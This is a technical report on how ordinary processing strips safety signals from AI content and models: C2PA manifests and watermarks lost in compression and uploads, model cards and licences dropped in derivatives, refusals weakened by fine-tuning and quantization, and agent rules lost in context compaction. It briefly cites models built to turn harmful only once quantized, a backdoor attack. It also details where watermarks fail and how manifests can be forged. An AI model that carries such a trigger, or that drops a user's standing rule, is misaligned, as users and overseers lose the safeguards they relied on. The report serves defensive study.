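# How Routine Processing Removes Safety Signals from AI Content and Models

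## What safety signals are and how they travel with content and models

A safety signal is information attached to content, data, a model or an agent that helps people or machines use it safely. Examples include an invisible mark showing that software made a picture, a developer's document listing a model's known risks, a licence that forbids certain uses of the model, and the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. When a user tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) "do not delete anything until I confirm", that instruction is also a safety signal.

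People usually change content and models after release. They compress pictures, translate texts, shrink models to fit cheaper hardware and cut long agent sessions down to summaries. Routine processing means any such change made for an ordinary purpose, such as size, speed, format, language or cleaning, with no intent to remove a safety signal, though it often removes one anyway. A silent loss occurs when the signal disappears while the content or model still works as before and there is no warning of the loss.

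### The journey of a picture

An image generated by ChatGPT carries two signals, according to an OpenAI help page. The first is a manifest, a signed record of the image's origin and edits. It is stored in the file's metadata, the data kept alongside the picture itself. The manifest follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and is known to the public as Content Credentials. The second signal is a watermark, a detectable pattern that Google DeepMind's SynthID technology adds to the pixels.

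The manifest relies on a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can check it with the matching public key to confirm who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since. Because the manifest ties its record to a hash of the picture, it is valid only for a picture with exactly the same bytes.

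The user then opens the picture in an editor and exports it as a smaller JPEG, which changes all of the picture data. An editor that does not support the standard either leaves the manifest out of the new file or copies it across with a hash that no longer matches. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, re-encoding breaks the match even when the picture looks the same. The watermark is still in the pixels, though it is probably a little weaker.

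Resizing an image can also remove its metadata. *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* describes an older test by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media. In some cases, a picture downloaded at its original size kept its metadata, but a rescaled one lost it. Michael Steidl, the council's managing director, suggested that the sites' quality staff might not know that their software did this. The test concerned captions and copyright notices, but some AI marks are stored in the same part of the file.

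When the user posts the picture, the platform may strip the metadata, and a mark that gets through may still have no effect. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's image generator as AI-made while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. The mark was in a standard metadata field that those platforms apparently did not check.

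Finally, a reader takes a screenshot. The phone makes a new file from the pixels on its display, so any metadata stored with the picture is lost. According to OpenAI's help page, SynthID can withstand common changes, including screenshots, but heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark undetectable. If the reader crops the picture heavily and sends it through a messaging app that compresses it again, a later check may find neither metadata nor a watermark, even though the street in the picture still looks flooded.

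### The journey of a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it learns in training and that determine its output. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of such models, along with a model card and a licence. The model card describes the model's uses, limits, tests and risks, and the licence includes usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses. The model's trained refusals travel inside the weights.

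A developer downloads the model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The model's refusals may weaken even if the examples are harmless, such as a few thousand customer letters. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of models trained to reason more briefly, cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that benign fine-tuning can damage safety training by disturbing a few critical directions in the weights.

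The developer then uploads the derivative model with a card of its own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that the original model's card is on average about twice as long as the derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A warning that the company wrote about its model may not appear on the new page.

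Somebody else quantizes the fine-tuned model to run it on a laptop, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. The smaller copy chats about as well as before, but it may refuse far fewer harmful requests, and someone who only uses it for customer letters wouldn't notice. Another user might instead merge the fine-tuned model with a second one, combining their weights into a single set. The merged model would have two parent models and two sets of terms.

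A stranger now downloads the quantized copy and uploads it again under a new name, filling in the licence field however they like. Laufer and colleagues found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-and-child pairs. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, which list forbidden uses. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which lists forbidden uses.

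The link back to the original company's model is only a tag on the page. If the uploader leaves it out, the lineage, the chain of parent models and datasets, breaks at that point. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues built depend on these tags, so their figures cover only derivatives whose uploaders declared a parent. Derivatives with no declared parent have probably lost more documentation, since missing model cards were far more common among models with no recorded family.

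### Silent loss, removal, forgery and absence

Deliberately removing a watermark to pass off a fake as a photograph is not a silent loss, even if the file ends up in the same state as it would after routine processing. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) distinguish ordinary degradation from deliberate attacks. Ordinary degradation happens on a mass scale whether or not anybody wants the mark gone, and resistance to it determines whether a watermark is useful in practice. Attackers know that a mark is present and often know the algorithm, and resistance to them determines whether the watermark is secure. A watermark can resist ordinary degradation well but deliberate attacks poorly.

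Unlike silent loss, which removes a true signal, forgery adds a false one. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists forgery under misattribution, in which someone adds or changes a manifest or watermark so that a real photograph appears synthetic or a synthetic one appears real. A valid signature does not fully protect against this, because it shows only that a record is unchanged since signing, and the record may have been untrue when it was signed.

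Some files never had a signal because the camera or AI tool did not attach one. Nobody can reliably tell from the finished file alone whether a signal was lost or never attached. OpenAI says its checker may find nothing in a picture its tools processed because the picture predates the signals, or because something later stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark.

Some cases fall between routine processing and deliberate removal. A platform that deliberately discards all metadata is still doing routine processing if its aim is to save space. Relicensing is harder to classify. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement, which would make part of the drift deliberate, but the data don't include developers' reasons for changing licences. An attacker can also exploit someone else's routine step. Egashira and colleagues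 demonstrated models that behave well at full precision but become harmful when a user quantizes them as part of normal use. In that case, the attacker is whoever prepared the model.

### Where a signal can live

Much of what happened on the two journeys depends on where the signal was.

A safety signal can be stored alongside the content or model, in metadata, a manifest, a model card or a licence file. This leaves room for detail, and people can read the signal without special tools. But the signal is lost whenever a program copies the content or model without it.

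A safety signal can be embedded in the content itself, as a watermark in pixels, sound or choice of words. A watermark travels with the content but usually holds little data. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that a watermark of a few dozen bits is in practice an identifier pointing to an external database, and becomes useless once nobody can reach that database.

A safety signal can be kept in a record separate from the content. A company stores the manifest on a server, along with a content fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the picture and barely affected by small changes. Anyone who later finds a copy without its manifest can compute the fingerprint again and look for a match. Processing the copy can't delete the stored record, but heavy changes can prevent a match. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026)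 also stresses the risk of false matches, which attach the wrong history to a picture. Stored records work well in combination with watermarks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes how a watermark can survive a screenshot and reconnect the copy with a fuller record on a server.

A safety signal in a model can be a trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. This behaviour is not stored in a separate file, so inspecting the downloaded files cannot show whether it is still there. The only direct test is to send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers.

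Some of an agent's safety signals are in its working text, the running record of instructions, results and messages that the model reads at each step. A standing rule such as "never send email outside the company" may exist only there. When the record grows too long, software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the shorter version can leave out the rule.

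### Why processing drops signals

Engineers accept a processing step if its output scores about as well as the original, or better, on some measure of quality. That measure usually does not cover the safety signal, so a step can erase the signal entirely and still be accepted.

For pictures, Q is roughly "looks the same", and JPEG compression is an example. The encoder cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step size and rounds to a whole number. In the standard table the step is 16 for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest, because eyes barely notice errors in fine detail. At strength 48, the coarsest pattern gives 48/16 = 3 and is recovered exactly, while the finest gives 48/99, which rounds to zero, so that pattern is lost. Bistroń and Piotrowski observe that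 fine, faint detail is also the easiest place to hide an invisible watermark, so discarding that detail removes any watermark hidden there. Zain (2011), in *Strict Authentication Watermarking with JPEG Compression (SAW-JPEG) for Medical Images*, concluded that a perfect compressor would remove every imperceptible watermark. Real compressors are imperfect, which leaves room for watermarks. Zain hid a hash in the dark border of an ultrasound image, one bit to each JPEG block, and recovered it exactly after compression at quality 60.

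For quantized models, Q is usually perplexity, a score of how well the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), together with accuracy on standard tasks. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of one family of methods, acknowledges that these measures are not sensitive to the behaviour that safety tests target. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized copies of six small open models. Nine of them would have passed a check of text quality alone, since their quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, but their rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

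Compaction follows the same pattern, with a summary judged by whether the agent can carry on with its task. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) attributes the loss of standing rules to this measure. A rule from an hour ago is not part of the current task, so the measure gives little reason to keep it in the summary.

Leaving the signal out of Q makes a loss possible and hard to notice, but how often a loss happens depends on the step. Kadadekar found no such hidden drop in 22 copies made with the milder settings of one common format, but found it in seven of eleven copies made with two other popular four-bit methods.

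Further processing cannot recover information that an earlier step discarded. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies to AI memory. If Z is a compressed version of X, and A is the answer to some later question, then I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The copy therefore cannot reveal more about the answer than the original did. For a safety signal, the question might be "did an AI system make this?", which few people consider when they compress a file. If the copy has lost the answer, only an outside source, such as a stored record, can restore it.

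### How small losses compound

If each step keeps a signal in 90% of cases, and the steps are independent, the signal survives five steps in 59% of cases (0.9⁵ = 0.59) and ten steps in 35%. To keep 90% after five steps, each step would have to keep about 98%. The rates need not be equal, and a single step can reduce overall survival to zero. For example, a screenshot never keeps a manifest, so the manifest is lost however well the other steps preserve it.

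The weak assumption behind the 59% figure is that losses at each step are independent. When Kazempourradi and colleagues applied many transformations to the same media, the copies of one source tended to succeed or fail together. Survival after five steps could range from 50%, if each step destroys the signal in a different tenth of the files, to 90%, if the same fragile files fail at every step.

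A processing step can also weaken a watermark while leaving it detectable, so that it fails at the next step even though a fresh watermark would have survived. But detection scores don't always fall with each step. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tracked eight watermarking methods through up to five successive AI edits, and scores for some methods rose at later steps. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits the information in the copy, not the score that an imperfect detector computes from it.

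Models are often derived from other models in several steps. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models that descends from one IBM release and spans five generations. As a rough calculation from their licence figures, if a licence passes unchanged from parent to child 85% of the time, it gets through five rounds unchanged 44% of the time. Some licence changes swap one permissive licence for another, and a few tighten the terms. But about 84% of changes fit a single ordering of licences that runs mostly from restrictive to looser terms.

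## Metadata in media files

Metadata is the easiest part of a file to throw away, because a picture looks exactly the same on a screen without it.

### The older formats

Three formats hold most of the metadata in photographs. EXIF holds the data a camera records, including the time, exposure, camera model and, on many phones, the GPS position. IPTC metadata is the data a news agency adds, such as a caption, credit and copyright notice. XMP, which Adobe developed, is a general container written in a structured text format, and it often holds the IPTC fields as well. In a JPEG, EXIF and XMP are stored in blocks before the compressed picture.

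In the IPTC field Digital Source Type, the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model made the whole item. Meta's image generator writes this field into the XMP block, but the field is unsigned. Young and colleagues class EXIF and IPTC as non-secure metadata because anyone with a free editing tool can change or delete the values without leaving a trace in the file.

### What the manifest records

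The C2PA manifest was built to fix that. It has three parts. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as "this software created it on this date". The claim lists those assertions, with a hash of each. The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives a worked example for a picture from a fictional company, Fabrikam. One assertion records the action ("created"), the date (15 March 2026), the software (Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5) and the source type (trainedAlgorithmicMedia). The source type comes from the same IPTC list that Meta uses, so C2PA and Meta mark AI content with the same term but store it in different containers. An optional assertion names the model. If someone edits a real photograph with AI, the new manifest starts with the action "opened", points back to the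 earlier version, and can mark which region the AI changed.

The location of the manifest depends on the file format. The May 2025 version of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, puts a JPEG's manifest in blocks called APP11 segments. Each segment can be at most 64 kilobytes, so a large manifest fills several in a row. In an MP4 video, the manifest goes into a "uuid" box before the video data. The designers would have preferred a box with its own name, but browsers based on Chromium refuse to play a file that has an unknown box at the top level. Some formats cannot contain a manifest. For example, if a JPEG XL picture is stored as a bare stream of image data, the creator has to keep the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file.

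### How the hash ties the record to the picture

Every standard manifest has exactly one hard binding, a hash of the file's bytes. The hash cannot cover the manifest, since the manifest contains the hash, so the record also lists the bytes to skip. A checking program, called a validator, then works in this order:

1. It checks the signature on the claim, using the public key in the signer's certificate.
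2. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash listed in the claim.
3. It hashes the file, leaving out the skipped bytes, and compares the result with the hard binding.

If a long video had only one hash, a player would have to download the whole file before checking it. The specification therefore allows a tree of hashes, in which each piece of video has its own hash and those hashes are repeatedly hashed together. A player can then check one piece using only a few hashes.

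The signer is usually the tool or service that made the file. OpenAI signs a ChatGPT picture, and a camera signs a photograph with a key stored in the device. The signer's certificate should trace back to an authority on a list that C2PA maintains. A publisher that wants its own name on the work adds a second signed statement, the identity assertion, whose format a separate working group defines.

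The January 2026 version of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), attributes only the "created" assertions to the signer. Statements from other sources, such as text a person typed in, go on a separate "gathered" list. A GPS position in the EXIF block is not the signer's statement, even when the hash covers it.

The cryptography is standard, but the system around it has flaws. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid and another checker reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The paper also describes an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, without any processing,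 because a certificate had expired.

C2PA uses a trusted timestamp to prove that a file was signed while its certificate was valid. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can swap the timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. IPTC (2026), in a set of answers for news organisations, lists timestamps among the fixes for problems in early versions of the standard. That looks too confident, since Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions up to 2.4, from April 2026.

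### What re-encoding does to the manifest

Suppose a website receives a signed JPEG 4,000 pixels wide and needs a copy 1,080 pixels wide. The software first decodes the file into a grid of coloured pixels in memory, which does not include the manifest. It then shrinks the grid and passes it to an encoder, which compresses it and writes a new file containing the picture and any metadata the program supplies. A program not written to handle APP11 segments, where the manifest is stored, does not supply them, so the manifest is lost even if nobody decides to delete it.

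The PNG standard requires an editor that doesn't support C2PA to delete the manifest whenever it changes the image data. PNG stores data in chunks with four-letter names, and the case of each letter has a meaning. The manifest's chunk is called "caBX", and the capital X marks it as unsafe to copy, meaning that it depends on the image data. Under the PNG specification from W3C, the web's main standards body, a program that has changed the image data must not copy an unsafe chunk that it doesn't recognise. *Safe to copy bit clarity*, a message on a W3C mailing list, considers a conversion from 16-bit to 8-bit colour, where the only visible change is some banding. The rule applies there too.

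Copying the manifest to the new file would be worse than dropping it. As in the JPEG export described earlier, the hash would no longer match, so a validator would report that someone changed the picture after signing. That report would be accurate, but the validator can't distinguish a website's resize from a forger's edit.

A change can break the match without altering any frame of the video. Streaming services cut video into fragments, each a separate file. If the fragments are joined back into one file, the video fails the check because the hashes cover different boxes in the two layouts.

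The processor should create a new manifest and sign it with its own key. The manifest records the original as the parent, the action the processor took, and a hash of the new bytes. The new file then contains both manifests, so a reader can trace its history. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) describes the result as a store with one manifest for each tool that handled the file.

To sign the files it produces, a processor needs software that supports the standard, a certificate, and a private key that its image servers can use safely. A news site that makes six sizes of every photograph has to sign six files for each one. Many video services keep one master copy and generate the stream for each viewer on demand. The specification requires their servers either to sign every stream as they make it or, if the output is identical each time, to sign it once and store the result.

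### What platforms do with uploaded files

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) directly tested what uploading does to a manifest. In October 2025, the newspaper made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file's manifest included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". It then posted the clip to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, by putting "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which people see only if they click through.

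Upload software probably treats all videos of the same type the same way, so a single clip is decent evidence of how each platform handled Sora videos that month. One clip from one tool isn't enough to estimate a rate, however.

Indicator published a larger audit of platform labels the same autumn. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts of AI images and video on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos from its built-in generator.

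Indicator's follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), tested platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but results still varied by platform, generation tool and upload device. IPTC then used the pattern of labeled and unlabeled items to work out which kind of metadata each platform seems to read. The table combines these findings and adds IPTC's July statement that TikTok checks uploads for manifests.

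| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Reads the C2PA manifest? | Reads the IPTC field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes |
| YouTube | About 50% | Yes, at least OpenAI's | Apparently not |
| TikTok | About a third | Yes | Apparently not |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Apparently not | Yes |

LinkedIn missed Meta's pictures because Meta's generator wrote only the IPTC field. Google and OpenAI put the mark inside a C2PA manifest, which Instagram apparently didn't read. Pinterest checked both places but still missed Google's files, because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA standard than OpenAI did, and Pinterest's software could not interpret it. IPTC recommends that generators write the mark in both places, which seems clearly right, since the extra field takes up only a few dozen bytes.

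These failures were partly the generators' fault, but that excuse has become weaker. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, listed the marks in a set of AI files before uploading them to four platforms. It found C2PA data in files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT and Runway. TikTok announced in July that it was taking a seat on C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from October, still describes most upload paths as stripping the manifest.

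Manifests are also rare outside social media. IPTC runs a crawler that fetches pictures from websites, most of them apparently news sites, and checks each one. By 1 July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%, up from four manifests in mid-May. OpenAI had signed six of the 15. Four were on IPTC's own website, so the share on other sites is lower. Thirteen passed validation, and one had an expired certificate. The last had a valid signature, but its hash no longer matched the picture. IPTC says this typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the picture, which is the copied-manifest failure described above.

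The crawl's 0.22% shows how rarely a reader of these sites would find a manifest. It is not a survival rate, because most of the other 6,830 pictures probably never had a manifest. Most cameras and editing programs don't sign anything.

### A label on the page is not a manifest in the file

Indicator's audit measured whether platforms displayed a label, so its 67% for LinkedIn does not mean that two thirds of the manifests survived. A platform can read the manifest when the file arrives, store the result in its own database, and show a label beside the post, but still send every viewer a copy with the manifest removed.

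LinkedIn overlays a small "cr" icon on pictures with valid Content Credentials, and clicking it shows the tool and the owner of the signing certificate. But IPTC found that the displayed picture has no manifest, so a user who saves it can't verify the label with a validator. If the user then posts the saved picture on another platform, that platform has no manifest to read, and the AI mark is lost unless a watermark or stored copy can restore it.

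Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. Counting labels can therefore understate how often platforms read the data and greatly overstate how often they preserve it. The Washington Post's test was small but informative because it recorded, for the same clip, both whether a platform showed a label and whether it kept the manifest. YouTube showed a notice but deleted the manifest.

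The label matters most to someone scrolling through one app, but only the manifest in the file helps a journalist check a picture that has been through three apps. California has passed a law against stripping this metadata.

### Why platforms strip metadata

Size is one reason platforms remove C2PA manifests. A manifest can hold thumbnails and the full manifests of earlier versions. A 40-kilobyte manifest would more than double the size of a 30-kilobyte preview image, and a platform serves billions of previews. C2PA acknowledges the problem in its guidance for developers and suggests compressing the manifest when it is large and the image is small.

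Image software and content delivery networks (companies whose servers keep copies of a site's files close to its readers) commonly discard metadata by default. IPTC warns publishers that they will probably have to reconfigure their own systems to keep it. It adds that most delivery networks have a setting that preserves metadata, and some have one specifically for C2PA data. When IPTC (2016) tested 15 social media sites, years before anyone used metadata to mark AI content, ten removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures.

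Privacy is the best argument for stripping metadata. A phone photograph of a child's birthday party may contain the coordinates of the family's home, and most people who post such a picture don't know this. A platform that deletes all metadata protects them without requiring them to understand EXIF. Keeping all metadata to preserve AI marks would expose their location.

The manifest can also reveal who made a file. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker captures footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to investigative reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Her files may therefore identify her, even though she used no AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency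 rules for AI, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an industry complaint.

IPTC points out that nobody has to enter identifying details, and C2PA tells developers to give creators control over what goes into the record. These points are fair but don't help the filmmaker much. She had that control when she was filling in a form that looked like any other installation screen, and she had no reason then to think about leaks. Platforms and newsrooms that strip the manifest benefit people like her.

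### Redaction and re-signing

Software can remove a filmmaker's location from metadata without deleting AI marks from pictures. C2PA allows redaction, the removal of a single assertion from an earlier manifest. The manifest's signature covers its claim, which contains only a hash of each assertion, so the signature remains valid after software deletes the assertion holding the location. The new manifest lists the deletion so that validators do not treat it as tampering. If the picture itself has not changed, the software can add an "update" manifest to record the redaction.

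A location in the ordinary EXIF block is harder to handle than data inside the manifest, because both ways of hashing the file have drawbacks. If the hash covers the EXIF block, a platform that deletes the coordinates breaks the match, even if it leaves the pixels unchanged. If the hash skips the block, the platform can delete the coordinates without breaking the match, but anyone else can also replace them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location out of the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in one of its photographs, and a conforming validator reported no error and displayed the false location. They propose that whoever removes the data should add a further signature. C2PA advises covering the EXIF data where possible and copying any value the signer is willing to vouch for into a signed assertion.

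In practice, few tools redact properly, as IPTC noted in July 2026. Until that changes, it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the newsroom strips every manifest from the incoming file and signs a new one in its own name, containing only what it is prepared to vouch for. This removes the filmmaker's details, but readers can still confirm that the video came from the newsroom and has not changed since it was signed.

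The file's history before it reached the newsroom can no longer be checked, so people have to trust the newsroom's account of it. If the original carried an AI mark, the mark survives only if the staff put it back. IPTC's answers quote Paul Reinitz, a consultant who used to work at Getty Images, as saying that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. The compromise is to use a trusted go-between, and its success depends on how well the go-between does the job.

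Social platforms could do something similar. They already decode and re-encode most of what people upload, so computing one more hash would add little work. A platform that doesn't want to vouch for strangers' statements could put the AI mark on the "gathered" list, which the specification does not attribute to the signer, and leave out the location. The obstacles are certificates, key handling and extra bytes on every file, and none looks very large for a company that already reads the manifest to draw its own label.

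## Watermarks in images, sound and video, and records kept elsewhere

A watermark can survive an upload that strips the manifest, depending on how each processing step changes the pixels or sound wave and whether the watermark's designers prepared it for that step.

### How a network hides a message in a picture

Most recent methods use two neural networks, an embedder that writes the mark and an extractor that reads it. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe an open example in *Pixel Seal*. The embedder takes a copy of the picture, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and a message of 256 bits (each a 0 or a 1). It produces a faint pattern, which the software enlarges to the picture's full size and adds to the pixels:

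marked picture = picture + α × (pattern × visibility map)

The strength α is 0.2 in the released model. The visibility map has high values along edges, where people miss small changes, and low values in flat areas such as sky. The extractor can read the mark without needing the original picture. It takes a shrunken copy of any picture and outputs 256 numbers between 0 and 1, which the software rounds to bits.

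Meta trained the embedder and extractor together, along with a third network that classifies pictures as marked or unmarked. Training pushes the embedder towards patterns that the extractor can read but the third network can't detect.

The mark becomes robust because the training software damages each marked picture before the extractor reads it. The software crops, resizes or rotates the picture, changes its brightness, or compresses it as JPEG. When the extractor gets bits wrong, corrections pass back through the damage to the embedder, which learns not to hide the mark in detail that JPEG discards. JPEG's rounding step would block these corrections, because a tiny change to its input usually leaves its output the same. The software therefore compresses the picture normally but passes the corrections back as if compression had changed nothing.

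Making a watermark less visible tends to make it less robust. Meta's training starts with a visible mark and fades it once the extractor can read it. When the researchers started at the final faint strength, the extractor got 50% of the bits right, the same as guessing. Training on higher-resolution images also helped. After a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression together, the extractor read 94% of bits correctly, compared with 68% for a version trained only on small copies.

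*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair of networks behind Google's watermark. Google adds the mark after the image has been generated, so one detector can cover pictures from many generators. Unlike Pixel Seal, SynthID has an output for whether a mark is present, separate from the message the mark carries. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

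### How many bits must match

An extractor produces bits for every picture, even a photograph that never had a watermark, so a checker needs a rule for how many bits must match the expected message. For example, it might accept a picture if at least 50 of a watermark's 64 bits match.

On an unmarked picture, each bit has roughly an even chance of matching. The chance of a false alarm is then

P(at least 50 of 64 match) = Σ C(64, i) / 2⁶⁴, for i from 50 to 64 ≈ 0.0000035

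where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 64. That is about one false alarm in 280,000 unmarked pictures. Requiring 51 matches would bring it below one in a million.

Now suppose the picture does carry the mark, and compression flips 10% of the bits. On average 6.4 bits are wrong, and the rule tolerates 14, so the checker accepts the picture 99.9% of the time. If heavier editing flips 25%, an average of 16 bits are wrong, and the checker accepts the picture only 34% of the time. A mark can therefore look reliable through several processing steps and then fail suddenly.

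This arithmetic assumes that bits behave like independent coin flips, which is only roughly true. Gowal and colleagues reject the assumption for unmarked pictures and set their threshold from a large collection of real pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that Pixel Seal's readings of unmarked pictures followed the coin-flip curve closely, but they tested only 85, far too few to confirm a rate of one in a million. Errors on marked pictures clearly cluster. After JPEG compression at quality 75, Pixel Seal at slightly reduced strength kept 98.8% of its bits. If errors were independent, about 5% of pictures would keep all 256 bits, but 32% did.

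### Images after ordinary processing

Kazempourradi and colleagues applied 14 ordinary operations to the 85 pictures. The table shows the share of bits that four open methods kept after compression and after a centre crop to half the width and height. A score of 50% means the mark is gone.

| Method | Bits in the mark | JPEG at quality 75 | Centre crop to half of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 99% | 83% |
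| Video Seal (Meta) | 256 | 100% | 50% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 100 | 100% | 51% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 32 | 99% | 96% |

These marks stayed readable after JPEG compression down to quality 50, shrinking to half size, blur and brightness changes. Cropping did much more damage to some methods. TrustMark nearly lost its mark after an everyday crop that kept 70% of each side. The older DWT-DCT method, from an open library that Stability AI has used, lost its mark at JPEG quality 75. Marks were also less reliable in small pictures, where each bit has fewer pixels to occupy. At a lower strength, Pixel Seal kept 96.5% of bits overall but only 93.6% on a set of 768-by-512 photographs.

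Google's results are better than any of these. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version offered to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, with the threshold set for one false alarm per thousand pictures. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked pictures at random edit strengths and 99.72% at the most severe. When the severe edits combined several changes, it detected 98%, while the next best method detected 56%. But Google chose the edits, set their strengths and compared its own product with rivals at their default settings, and outsiders can't repeat the test without access to the model. The gap is large enough that the ranking is probably right, but the exact percentages may not hold for edits Google didn't include.

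Tests of screenshots disagree partly because researchers define a screenshot differently. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* simulates one by shrinking the picture to 75%, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging it again. The marks in the table withstood similar steps one at a time, so they would probably survive this combination. In another part of their benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues placed the picture inside an image of a screen, as happens when a phone captures the app around a post, and TrustMark failed. Cropping the screenshot to exactly the original picture would probably make the mark readable again, but few people crop that precisely.

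### Video

Video services re-encode almost everything, usually with H.264 or H.265, which store most frames as differences from neighbouring frames. This can easily erase a faint watermark. At default strength, Pixel Seal and Video Seal kept more than 98% of their bits after a common H.264 setting, but each dropped below 95% on one of the six clips that Kazempourradi and colleagues used. Doubling the strength fixed both failures. Raising it much further reduced Video Seal's bit accuracy from 100% to 95%, because compression also damages strong patterns and the extractor had not been trained on them.

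Souček and colleagues report lower figures for their own method. About 86% of bits match after video compression, and 68 to 70% match when a crop and a brightness change are added. Their tests probably included harsher settings. Requiring 167 of a mark's 256 bits (65%) to match keeps false alarms below one in a million, so a typical video at 86% passes easily, but one at 68% has almost no margin.

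Speeding up a video by dropping frames does little harm to its watermark, since each remaining frame still carries the mark. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested the Video Seal watermark on five AI-made clips at 1.25 times normal speed, and it survived in all five. Heavy noise erased it in one of the five.

### Sound

Audio watermarks pair networks in the same way. AudioSeal, an open method from Meta, adds a faint sound to the recording, and training encourages it to place that sound where louder ones hide it. Its detector scores the audio moment by moment, so it can find the watermark in part of a clip. The watermark carries a message of only 16 bits.

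Ordinary music compression barely affects detection of two open audio watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip after MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, a very low quality, and after AAC at 64. WavMark's detector found 97% after MP3 and 100% after AAC.

Whether an audio watermark survives a phone call depends largely on which frequencies carry it. Narrowband calls sample sound 8,000 times a second, which removes every frequency above 4,000 hertz. In a test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, AudioSeal's standard version, which puts its mark mostly below 2,000 hertz, kept 99.9% of bits. The version for live streams, which puts most of its mark between about 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, fell to 50.5%.

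Neural codecs are a newer problem for audio watermarks. MP3 keeps an approximation of the original sound wave, but a neural codec turns speech into a short string of codes and generates new sound from them. Anything the codes don't describe, such as a watermark, may be lost. In *Latent Audio Watermarking*, AudioSeal's detection ranged from 55% to 91% with one neural codec, DAC, depending on the codec's setting, and fell to zero with another, TiCodec. WavMark scored zero with both. AudioSeal's designers included a neural codec in training, which may explain why it did better on DAC.

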